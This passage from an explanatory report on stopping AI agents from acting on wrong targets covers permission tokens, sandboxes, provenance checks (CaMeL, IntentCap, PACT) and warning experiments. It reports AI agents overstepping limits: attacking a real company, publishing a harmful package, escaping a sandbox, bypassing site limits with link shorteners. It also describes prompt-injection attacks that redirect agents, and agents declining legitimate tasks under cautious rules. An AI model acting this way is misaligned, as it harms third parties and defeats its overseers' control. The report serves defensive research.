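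Holder-binding also doesn't limit an agent's own permissions. If the agent legitimately holds a production token and its private key, it can still sign a mistaken deletion request.

### Macaroons and attenuation

An agent often passes part of a job to another agent, which should get less access than the first. Deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one is called attenuation. With ordinary tokens, the first agent has to request the weaker token from the authorization server. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder make one without contacting the server.

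A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short code from which nobody can feasibly work out the key. The service keeps a secret root key K and computes the first signature from it. Each new caveat then uses the previous signature as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
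s1 = HMAC(s0, "database = test-copy")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = delete-rows")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:30")
```

The first agent hands over the identifier, the three caveats and s3, but not the earlier signatures. When the second agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s3, and then checks the request against each caveat. To remove the time limit, the second agent would need s2, which it cannot calculate from s3. It can add a fourth caveat, so it can narrow the macaroon further but never widen it.

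This protects production from the second agent. The first agent still has s0 and can do everything it allows, so whoever sets up the job should add the caveats before any agent receives the macaroon. A basic macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. If somebody writes "database = production" in the first caveat by mistake, the service will enforce the wrong restriction.

### AgentCap: a permit for each call

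*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these restrictions and reports tests of it with language-model agents. The agent has no standing key. It proposes a tool call and states a purpose, and a policy engine outside the model checks the proposal against a developer's rules. If the rules allow the call, the engine signs a token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and number of calls allowed.

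A gateway in front of the tool checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining budget, and whether anyone has revoked it. It also checks that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, and that the call matches the token's action and resource. In the published banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can pass a token to a sub-agent, but only for the same action and resource and never with a larger budget or a later expiry.

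The short lifetime limits what someone can do with a stolen token, but it doesn't stop a wrong-target action. An agent that means to clear the test copy but names production will request a production token, and 30 seconds is enough time to use it. To prevent the error, the policy has to allow deletion only on the test copy. In one small scenario, tokens with only a time limit and a budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in that scenario and still completed the intended work.

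Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran their main tests on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones, and InjecAgent, a similar set of prompt-injection tests with 1,054 attacked cases. They built 51 ordinary cases for InjecAgent themselves. They ran GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 on each benchmark, with and without AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Lost success on ordinary tasks |
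|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The drop in successful attacks is far too large to be chance. The losses on ordinary tasks are less certain, because they amount to about three, seven, two and one tasks, and each figure comes from a single run. On the attacked tasks, changes in the agents' success at their original work ranged from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 4.2.

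Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a gateway in front of the tools cannot prevent. The rest exploited gaps in the policy, such as an unprotected argument that the attacker filled in. AgentCap also checks the source of certain arguments, such as a payment's recipient, and the benchmark results do not separate the improvement due to that check from the improvement due to the narrow tokens.

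The policies were also well matched to the tests. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote them from descriptions of the tools and the benchmark's tasks, then left them unchanged during the runs. They compared AgentCap with Progent, an earlier system in which the model generates a policy for each task. Progent let through about as many attacks, but agents completed only 68.0% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap, because the generated policies often blocked legitimate values they didn't cover. A company whose agents get unfamiliar tasks every day might see a drop in completed tasks closer to Progent's. A policy written by hand can also contradict itself. In the customer-service example, no agent could obtain permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

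AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value at every refusal. Three refusals in a row lower it to 0.27, and the system then revokes all the agent's permissions. This seems useful against an agent that keeps trying new targets after the first one fails, but it penalizes an honest mistake heavily. The banking policy, for example, requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. With the default settings, one refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could send money again.

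The checks add almost no delay. Issuing a token took a median of 0.07 milliseconds and verifying it took 0.08, while a language model typically takes seconds to generate its next step. These figures exclude the steps an agent takes after a refusal, which probably add more delay.

### Taking permissions back

Agents also need different permissions at different points in a job. Suppose a developer gives an agent access to production for an urgent repair, then later in the same session asks it to empty the test copy. If the agent still has production access, a command sent to the production address by mistake will succeed.

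In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses that term for this leftover access and tests PORTICO, a system that removes it from coding agents. A developer writes a contract listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end that temporary access. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, PORTICO gives it a handle, a reference that works only for that file and only until one of the listed events occurs.

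The loan ends when the tests pass, and PORTICO then removes the handle from the agent's list of tools. The agent may still remember the file's name, but PORTICO rejects any call that uses the old handle. The agent cannot end or extend the loan by writing that it has finished or needs more time. Either change requires an event the agent cannot fake, such as a test that PORTICO started or a decision by a person.

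To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same loans at the same moments but never ended them. Each version had ten runs, all of which included an attempt to reread a borrowed file after the loan should have ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. Both completed the task every time. In six further cases, a scripted agent tried to write a file, alter version-control data or contact an outside server through an old handle. PORTICO stopped all six attempts, and the version without revocation stopped none. The results were the same in six cases with a live model that had been told to reuse its handle. These tests confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access on its own.

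Another test placed tempting but forbidden resources within the agent's reach, in 17 scenarios with five runs each. The main model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, did something forbidden in every run with full access, in 82% of runs with a fixed list of allowed tools and paths, and in 86% with an ordinary sandbox. With PORTICO it did so in none of the 85 runs. The same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so the zero mostly means that no call got past the monitor.

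PORTICO reduced task success more than AgentCap did in most of AgentCap's tests. On 37 coding tasks with five runs each, agents succeeded in 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with the fixed list. When PORTICO could not lend anything beyond the initial permissions, success fell to 21%. A narrow starting set is therefore mostly useful when there is a good way to extend it.

The main model completed all 14 tasks from real Python projects with or without revocation. In supplementary tests with other models, agents completed 31 of 42 cases under PORTICO and all 42 when permissions never ended. Santos-Grueiro attributes the difference to loans that ended too early, contracts with no way to renew them, and models that did not repeat the request. Each loan also adds one turn, because the handle appears only at the next step. The paper does not report the delay in seconds.

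### The PocketOS deletion with a narrower key

At PocketOS, an agent found a key and deleted production data with it. Suppose the key had instead been a signed token for one service and one operation, such as adding a web address to a site:

```
audience  = https://domains.host.example
operation = add-address
expires   = 14:30
```

The agent would still have found the token and could still have sent it to the hosting company's storage service with a command to delete the data. The storage service would verify the signature, then reject the command because the token's audience didn't match the service's own address. If the hosting company ran domains and storage as a single service, the audience would match, but the service would still reject the command because the token allows "add-address", not "delete". In both cases, the server rejects the command before any code touches the data. Neither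 check depends on why the agent sent the command or whether it had classified the data as test data.

Limiting the key to one service and one operation would not be enough if its proper job had been to delete old test data, because a token that allows "delete" on the storage service also allows it in production. The token would need a third field, such as `resource = volume/test-copy`, and the service would have to compare that field with the volume in the command.

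Suppose an administrator's key is in another file that the agent can read. The storage service refuses the first request and returns an error message: this token cannot delete volumes. An agent trying to finish the job may then search for a key that can. If it resends the command with the administrator's key, the service deletes the data, because it checks each request separately. The narrow token has delayed the deletion by a minute or so, and may even have prompted the search.

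### Shells and browsers

A general-purpose tool like a shell or a browser makes such a search easy. With a shell, the agent can read files, write a program and send a request anywhere, all through a single line of text. A tool with a fixed purpose has a fixed destination, or at least an argument that a program can check.

Four sets determine what an agent can reach this way. Let N be the systems the network allows it to contact, K the secrets it can read, R(k) the systems that accept a particular secret k, and O the systems that act on requests from anyone. The agent can then act on every system in

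N ∩ (O ∪ R(k₁) ∪ R(k₂) ∪ …), for all k in K.

A wrong-target action is impossible only if that whole set lies within P, the permitted targets. One forgotten key adds everything it opens to the set. The agent's owner can reduce N with network rules and K by removing secrets, but cannot control O.

Several of the incidents in 2026 involved systems in O. The Philadelphia police accept tips from anybody, and PyPI lets anybody register and publish a package. The real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had a public web application. If an agent can exploit a flaw in such an application, the system behind it is also in O for that agent. Better credentials for the agent would have changed none of these cases, because only a network rule could have kept it away from these systems.

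A network rule usually blocks all of the agent's outgoing traffic except to a short list of addresses. This works well when production and the test copy run on different machines, because the agent's machine can be allowed to reach only one of them. The rule cannot separate them when both share a single address, as they often do at a cloud company whose customers manage everything through one web service. In that case, the agent needs a credential that is valid for only one of the two systems.

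An address on the list can also redirect to a site that isn't on it. Link-shortening services, which Anthropic found Claude using to get around limits, work this way. A filter that checks only the first address would let a short link through to a forbidden site, so it has to check every redirect.

An agent using a developer's browser can act in every account the developer is logged in to, whereas a fresh browser profile has no logged-in sessions. Similarly, when local tools take their credentials from the environment, a shell running under the same user account can often read those credentials too. A common solution is to keep the credential on another machine, which adds it to requests for one approved address as they pass through. The agent can then use the credential at that address but cannot copy it or send it anywhere else.

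Some systems try to check the shell command itself. PORTICO works out which files, network addresses and version-control changes a command involves, and it refuses any command it cannot classify unless a person approves. Santos-Grueiro tested this on commands that agents had used, not on the full shell language, and makes no guarantees about paths that bypass the monitor. A short command can start a long script whose destinations may not appear in the command.

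### Anthropic's sealed environments

Anthropic ran the evaluations involved in the July incidents on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. The networks around those evaluations did not protect other people's systems in the same way.

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had depended mostly on one layer of protection, which was setting up each test environment correctly. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cyber evaluations in a sandbox without internet access by default. The sandbox's only outside connection should be to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this setup before each evaluation.

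The testers should also have the model look for holes in the sandbox, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. Humans should supervise the attempt closely and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, the attempt happens inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, so that agents have less reason to widen their search. The other layers are limits stated in the prompt and real-time monitoring.

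Anthropic's own review shows why verification matters. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's internal sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

However, Anthropic cites a disclosure by OpenAI that OpenAI models had escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. Any claim that a sealed network makes an action impossible therefore assumes that the sandbox has no flaw the agent can find, and that assumption gets weaker as models get better at finding flaws. Anthropic said in August that it had moved its high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and was having unreleased models try to escape so that it could find and fix weaknesses.

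Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each failed independently once in a hundred runs, both would fail once in ten thousand. In the July environment, the same misunderstanding between two companies made both the network setting and the prompt wrong. A test that tries to contact an outside address before each run would have caught the error, regardless of what anyone believed about the configuration.

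Anthropic notes that the internet access the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut live web access for its own internal evaluations. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, adds that the cut covers all internal evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents.

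That removes the live web from N for those tests, including every public form and registry in O, but Anthropic now has to test web research on saved pages or imitation sites. More practice on imitations could strengthen the tendency that Mythos 5 showed in training to excuse reckless actions because a site is not real. Customers' agents still work on the live web. A sealed network would stop them from doing jobs like booking travel or answering email, which require reaching companies and people their owners could not have listed in advance.

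## Deciding who may fill in the destination

Suppose a company's accounts agent pays forty suppliers a month, including Calder Packaging Ltd, which sells boxes, and Calder Packing Ltd, which supplies temporary warehouse staff. A clerk types "pay Calder's March invoice", meaning the box company's bill for £4,200. The agent searches the supplier file for "Calder", finds both firms and pays the £4,200 to the staffing company.

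Types, credentials and network rules would all allow this payment, because the agent must be able to pay both firms every month. To prevent the error, the system needs a rule about who or what may fill in the payee for this payment.

### Four ways to set the payee

In the loosest design, the payee field is free text, and the bank pays whatever account number the agent enters. AgentDojo's banking tool works this way. Check digits may catch a mistyped number, but they can't catch a valid number that belongs to the wrong Calder or to a fraudster who sent the company a fake invoice.

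With a closed list of saved payees, the server rejects the fraudster's account but accepts either Calder. Some errors can also now come from whoever maintains the list instead of from the agent. If a clerk has saved the staffing company's account number under the box company's name, the agent can pick the right name and still pay the wrong firm.

The server can shorten the list for each job. It could offer only suppliers with an unpaid invoice, and refuse any payment that doesn't match the supplier and amount on one of those invoices. The £4,200 would then reach the staffing company only if that company had also billed exactly £4,200. Few other actions have a second record to check against, though, and an email to one of two colleagues called Alex has none.

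A stricter design sets the payee before the agent starts. The clerk clicks "pay" beside the box company's invoice, and the agent gets a tool for paying that invoice, with no payee argument. The agent can still check the delivery note, pick a payment date or hold the payment back, but it cannot use the tool to pay anyone else. The clerk still has to choose between the same two names and can pick the wrong one. A workflow could take the supplier from the original purchase order instead, but then whoever raised the order could make the same mistake. In either case, if someone chooses the wrong supplier, every later step can work as designed and the money can still go to the wrong company.

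The payee also has to stay fixed until the money moves. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) proposes a permission that works once, for one exact call. A trusted component computes a hash, a short code derived from the call's arguments, and ties the permission to that code and to the destination. The last component before the payment recomputes the hash from the actual call and refuses the call if the two differ. Nobody could then use a permission for a 12.00 refund to issue one for 1,200.00. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard. The model still proposes the call, so if it names the staffing company as payee and the policy allows that, the hash check will let the wrong payment through.

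Provenance is the record of where a value came from, and a provenance rule restricts which sources may supply the payee. The rule might accept a payee from the clerk's request or the supplier file but never from an email or an invoice. That blocks the fraudster's account number even if the bank would accept it. The rule prevents a mix-up between the two Calders only if the trusted source identifies exactly which one to pay.

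| Payee field | Account number planted in an invoice | Agent confuses the two Calders | Who can still cause a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Possible | Possible | The agent, or anyone whose text it reads |
| Closed list | Blocked | Possible | The agent, or whoever maintains the list |
| Fixed before the start | Blocked | Blocked | Whoever fixes the payee or maintains the supplier file |
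| Traced to a trusted source | Blocked | Blocked if the source names one firm exactly | Whoever writes the request, maintains the file or decides which sources to trust |

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, was an early system to track provenance for agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but nothing that tools return, and it writes a Python program for the whole job. A quarantined model reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts values from it, but has no tools. In simplified form, a program for the Calder payment might be:

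```
invoice = read_email("March invoice from Calder")
payee   = quarantined_model("Who should we pay?", invoice)
amount  = quarantined_model("How much?", invoice)
pay(payee, amount)
```

Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in the email to send the supplier file to a stranger. The program has no step for that, and nothing in the email can add one. But if the instruction is to pay a different account, the quarantined model may return that account, and the program will pay it. CaMeL therefore also records which sources each value depends on and checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy could block any payment whose payee depends on an email.

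Under that policy, the privileged model has to write a program that gets the payee from the supplier file instead. The policy allows a search of the file for "Calder", which can return either firm. CaMeL therefore prevents the attacker from filling in the payee field, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the clerk's request.

The provenance record can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without any extra policies. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing the applicants. The first two agents treated the text from the database as untrusted. The coordinating agent then put the summary into a written request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants'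 details to an outside address.

The proposed remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. The gap was small in practice, but it would exist wherever an accounts agent hands payments to a second agent in plain English.

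### IntentCap: one source for each field

An agent's model receives the user's request, manuals, tool descriptions and tool results as one stream of text, so any of them can end up determining any argument. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, describe a system called IntentCap, from September, that assigns each field of a permission to one of four sources:

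- The user's request supplies the goal, the objects to work on, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a company manual, supply the procedure.
- Tool descriptions supply the available calls and the scope of their credentials.
- Results that come back during the job supply observed values, such as figures for a spreadsheet.

In IntentCap's main example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the work in a named code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names an attacker's repository. A list of banned addresses would not help if that repository is on a legitimate site. IntentCap refuses the call to the attacker's repository because a PDF may never supply a repository name. The same rule also prevents an accident in which the extraction step joins all the text and the agent mistakes a table heading for the repository name.

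The Calder payment would go through IntentCap in four steps. The clerk selects Calder Packaging in a form, and trusted code records the most the agent may do: one payment of up to £5,000 to that supplier. A language model then reads all the material and proposes a lease, a short-lived permission that specifies the operation, payee, limit and expiry. For the payee, the proposal must include a witness, a pointer to the part of the clerk's request from which the model copied the name. An ordinary program then compares the lease with the clerk's authority and follows the witness back to the request. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead and uses up the lease.

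The comparing program is deterministic, meaning that the same lease and the same records always produce the same answer. No wording in an invoice can persuade it. The model, by contrast, may be wrong or under an attacker's complete control, and Zheng and colleagues design for that case. This is why a lease can only narrow what the user authorised. If a lease could widen it, whoever controlled the model could add a payee. Let A be the user's authority, L a lease, and L′ the lease that an agent passes to a sub-agent. The checker enforces

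L′ ⊆ L ⊆ A.

A bad proposal can at worst pick something the user had already allowed. This limit is strong when A contains one supplier, but if the clerk has authorised payments to "approved suppliers", A contains both Calders, and a lease for the staffing company passes.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four existing benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a customer-service set. To test whether the four categories matter, the researchers merged them into a single category of trusted text. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). When they merged only two categories, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50%.

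The tests used recorded events rather than live agents. They show that the checker applies its rules correctly and that the rules depend on keeping the sources apart, but not how many tasks an agent would finish under IntentCap. Zheng and colleagues leave full attacks, delays and attempts to fool the labelling of sources to later work. Labelling is already awkward when a clerk pastes a supplier's email into the request, because the text arrives as the user's words. The prototype refuses to take destinations from pasted text, which is safe but means that it also refuses correct account numbers.

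### Context-to-Execution Integrity: what influenced the choice

An email can determine which payee an agent chooses even when the payee's entire identifier comes from a trusted file. Suppose a fraudulent message contains no account number but says that "the Calder that sends staff" is owed £4,200. The agent then selects the staffing company from the supplier file.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) treats that payee as influenced by the email. Its system marks certain fields as protected, including recipients, file paths and approvals. Untrusted text may not influence a protected field directly, and the software refuses the call if it cannot establish what influenced one. With a commercial model whose inner workings are hidden, a separate step that sees only trusted data and approved values fills in the protected fields.

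Untrusted text can still be used through what Santos-Grueiro calls a typed release, in which trusted code takes one narrow value from the text, validates it, and approves it for one field only. For the Calder payment, the code could read an invoice number from an email, look it up in the company's ledger, and release the matching supplier for the payee field. The same email could not set the approval field, even if it contained the word "approved".

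A final gate then checks that each protected field in the exact action has a valid source, that the action's effect is the authorised one, and that the action is allowed at this point. The last check matters because an email could get the agent to pay twice without changing the payee. Of 20 constructed attacks, a version that checked only the sources of arguments rejected 12, while the full gate rejected all 20. Both versions allowed all six legitimate actions.

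Another comparison used 192 cases in which untrusted text contained a value for a protected field. A schema alone let unauthorised values through in every case. The full gate let none through and still admitted the legitimate calls. In a separate run, four models wrote 240 actions freely and proposed 45 unauthorised field values, none of which reached a tool. The models therefore could not be relied on to avoid unauthorised values, at least in cases designed to elicit them.

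Agents in the live tests often failed to finish their work. In 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, and agents safely completed 231, or 58%. Of the rest, 73 produced output the software could not read, 61 never obtained authorisation for their changes, and 35 ran with authorisation but did the task badly. In 720 AgentDojo runs across six experimental conditions, agents safely completed 199. Neither test has a matching figure for agents without the gate, so nobody can calculate the gate's effect on completion. The 61 coding runs without authorisation, about 15% of the total, are the failures the gate is most likely to have caused, though some of those changes may have deserved refusal.

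### Planted instructions and honest confusion

Most of these tests measure whether an attacker can redirect an agent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) reports finding no benchmark of agents misreading honest requests that fully suited the study, partly because many agent-safety benchmarks concentrate on prompt injection and other failures. A system can therefore get a perfect security score without being tested on a request that could refer to either of two Calders.

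Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured how often agents act on the wrong target by mistake. They gave five models 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. Agents that had to act at once chose the right tool every time, but in 26% of 300 runs they used it on the wrong person, document or event. The rate was also 26% when agents chose from a retrieved set of candidates. This is fairly direct evidence that a closed list does not stop an agent from confusing the items on it.

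The 26% probably overstates the danger for two suppliers with similar names. These agents could not ask a question, and some tasks had no correct answer, so any action on them counted as an error. The published rates imply that those tasks and tasks that depended on dates or times account for 65 of the 78 errors. Agents made errors in 20% of runs when two people or objects shared a name, but none on near-duplicate records or colliding customer accounts. A clerk's vague reference to "Calder's invoice" may therefore be more dangerous than the similar spelling, though none of the tasks involved payments.

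Suresh Babu and Indukuri also let agents decline to act when no candidate was clearly the best fit. Wrong-target actions fell to zero, but completed tasks fell from 74% to 32%. Agents declined to act in 68% of runs, although only about 8% had no correct answer. The rule also relied on instructing the model to compare the candidates, so the absence of wrong-target actions in 300 runs does not guarantee that the next run will avoid one.

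ProvenanceGuard, which She and colleagues built, checks for ambiguity in a separate step. It first traces the tool and its arguments to evidence in the request or in earlier results. A language model that has not seen the agent's choice then looks for other actions that the evidence supports equally well, and the system blocks the call if the model finds any. "Pay Calder's invoice" should fail this test, because the request and the supplier file support paying either firm.

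On 148 recorded runs in which an agent had acted wrongly, mostly on an incomplete request, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of the errors, averaged over 11 models. A model simply instructed to judge the action missed 44.3%. On office tasks, ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% of the errors in 62 faulty runs and interrupted 13.0% of successful runs. Language models carry out the checks, so ProvenanceGuard is a monitor and not a forcing function. Its test for whether a request has several readings could still be useful before a stricter mechanism takes over, since it would prompt a question to the clerk while the payee was still undecided.

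### When the destination turns up during the task

The payee can be fixed in advance only if somebody knows the destination at the start, and often nobody does. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and names only the file it is stored in, so the agent has to get the account number from that file. A rule that payees must come from the user blocks this legitimate payment as well as a fraudulent one.

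Some of the loss comes from rules that are too coarse. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of an agent that summarises a web page and emails the summary to the user's boss. The page has to influence the body of the email but should never influence the choice of recipient. Their system, PACT, assigns each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and each role has its own rule about acceptable sources. They ran it on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and 27 attacks. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed by the three models they call the strongest.

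| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

Both systems stopped every attack on these models, but the rates imply that only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded without a defence. The defences also lowered the share of tasks completed by 4 to 29 percentage points. Fan and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves as a competitor to their own system, and another team might have configured it more favourably.

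*Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026) tested CaMeL with the kind of rule the Calder payment needs, requiring arguments such as the recipient and the amount to come from trusted fields. Attacks succeeded in 1.0% to 1.7% of cases, but agents completed only 13.3% of the tasks without an attack.

AgentDojo may even understate how often CaMeL stops agents from completing tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. All 60 of *AgentDyn*'s own tasks do, such as buying something from a shop that first requires the customer to log in. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 51.7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 60.0%. With CaMeL, every model completed 0%, because CaMeL writes its program before it has read anything.

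The set-up put cautious systems at a disadvantage, because Li and colleagues told agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything. Even so, a system that never completes this kind of task is useless for it. DRIFT, which also starts with a plan but can approve changes to it, did better. With GPT-4o, agents using DRIFT completed 30.0% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases, compared with 37.8% without a defence.

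Typed releases can avoid the problem when a trusted record exists. The agent may take an invoice number from an email, provided that the ledger determines which supplier it belongs to. If the company has never paid a supplier, the ledger has no entry for it, and a person has to create one. This delays the payment, but a company has the most reason to accept a delay when it first pays an unknown account.

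### Permissions that a model writes

Somebody has to decide which fields to protect and which sources to trust. Santos-Grueiro wrote policies covering 24 kinds of action and 149 fields. An audit before the final version found 18 problems, nine of them high-severity. One was a policy that accepted approval in ordinary prose. A company with hundreds of tools will want a model to write its policies.

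Language models make many errors when they write access policies, and they tend to grant too much access. In the tests in *RAISE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excessive permission, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6%. Their failure rates for excessive restriction were lower, at 20.3% and 12.4%. People notice that a policy is too strict as soon as they can't do their job, but one that is too generous can go unnoticed until an agent uses it on the wrong target.

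*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a model turning a hospital rule that gives access to "the assigned nurse" into a policy that gives access to any nurse. When a model wrote policies in a single attempt, 60% of those that depended on ownership lacked the necessary condition. The same error would be serious in an accounts department, where it would turn a rule for "the supplier on this invoice" into a rule for any supplier. The policy would have correct syntax and work on every legitimate payment, so a quick test would not reveal the error.

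Labelling is easier than writing whole policies but still produces errors. On 20 real tools, PACT's automatic labels were correct for 87.1% of argument roles and 77.4% of argument sources. Fan and colleagues have the software default to the less trusted source when a label is uncertain, which turns some of these errors into refusals, but a wrong label assigned with high confidence can still let an email supply a payee.

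IntentCap limits this damage by letting the model propose permissions only within what a person has authorised. If the clerk has selected Calder Packaging in a form, the checker will reject a lease for "any supplier". If the clerk has only typed "Calder", a person, program or model has to match that name to one supplier before the checker can compare the lease with it.

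## Training and warning agents to stop at a wrong target

An agent that asked which firm the clerk meant by "pay Calder's invoice" would have avoided the wrong payment, even without a rule about the payee. Developers try to get this kind of caution by training the agent to be careful and by putting warnings in its prompt or in the text its tools return. In both cases the agent can still make the wrong tool call, and the outcome depends on how it uses the information it has.

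To stop at a wrong target, an agent has to notice that something about the target is doubtful. Opus 4.7 barely noticed when its permission was in doubt. The agent also has to read the evidence fairly, which Mythos 5 did not do. Then it has to stop, even though stopping usually means failing the task, and the early version of Opus 4.6 had no working way to stop.

### Replaying the attack on the real company

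A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same transcript can continue in different ways. In a method called resampling, researchers cut a transcript off shortly before an important action, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it takes the action. Then they change one thing in the transcript and repeat the process. If the rate changes, the edit probably caused it. When a replay lasts several turns, another model simulates the tools' replies, so no action reaches a real system.

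Anthropic resampled the transcript of Opus 4.7's attack on the real company in three edited versions. The first included a domain registration record for a business several years old, showing who registered the web address and when. In the second, one of the company's systems returned a production banner saying that access was not permitted. The third put a more forceful prohibition on access in the user's turn, where an agent's instructions normally come from.

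| What the agent saw | Only read pages or data | Changed data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Any action on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Production banner | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference. Anthropic had expected this, because the agent already believed the company was real. Its mistake was believing it had permission, which the banner directly contradicted. A red prompt showing only "PRODUCTION" is more like the registration record than the banner, because it gives no new information to an agent that thinks it may work on production. A better warning would state who may use the system and for what.

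The agent's reasoning questioned ownership or authorisation without being asked in only 1.5% of re-runs, although the agent always acknowledged the problem when somebody asked who had authorised the attack. The banner probably helped by prompting the agent to consider a question it would otherwise have skipped.

The operator's note worked best, but an operator can write one only if they know that this company is reachable and off limits. Nobody knew that in the actual incident, and an operator who did could have blocked the company's address instead. A banner is more practical in this respect, because a system's owner can put one up without knowing which agents will arrive.

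The 0% rate doesn't mean that the note made the attack impossible. The percentages fit 48 replays of each version, and a true attack rate of up to about 6% could plausibly produce no attacks in 48 replays. The note was also more forceful than the banner and in a more authoritative place, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the position.

Each resampled run begins after the agent has already taken about 1,800 actions trying to break into systems, so what it does next may partly continue that behavior. The made-up replies are also imperfect copies of real ones. Language models graded most of the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between versions than in any single rate.

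### Warnings wear off

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Anthropic replayed the moment when it was about to commit to publishing a harmful package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays whatever evidence it saw. Adding a line of tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica stopped the agent from publishing the package by its original route in every replay, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

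The timing of a warning also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the agent's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it examined closely. If so, scope rules at the top of a prompt may work less well, because they may be hundreds of actions old when the agent reaches a wrong target. The experiment did not test that directly, and a rule given at the start might keep the agent from forming the plan at all. Still, software could easily repeat the rule just before any call to a system outside the expected ones. Even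 then, one replay in ten did not stop at once.

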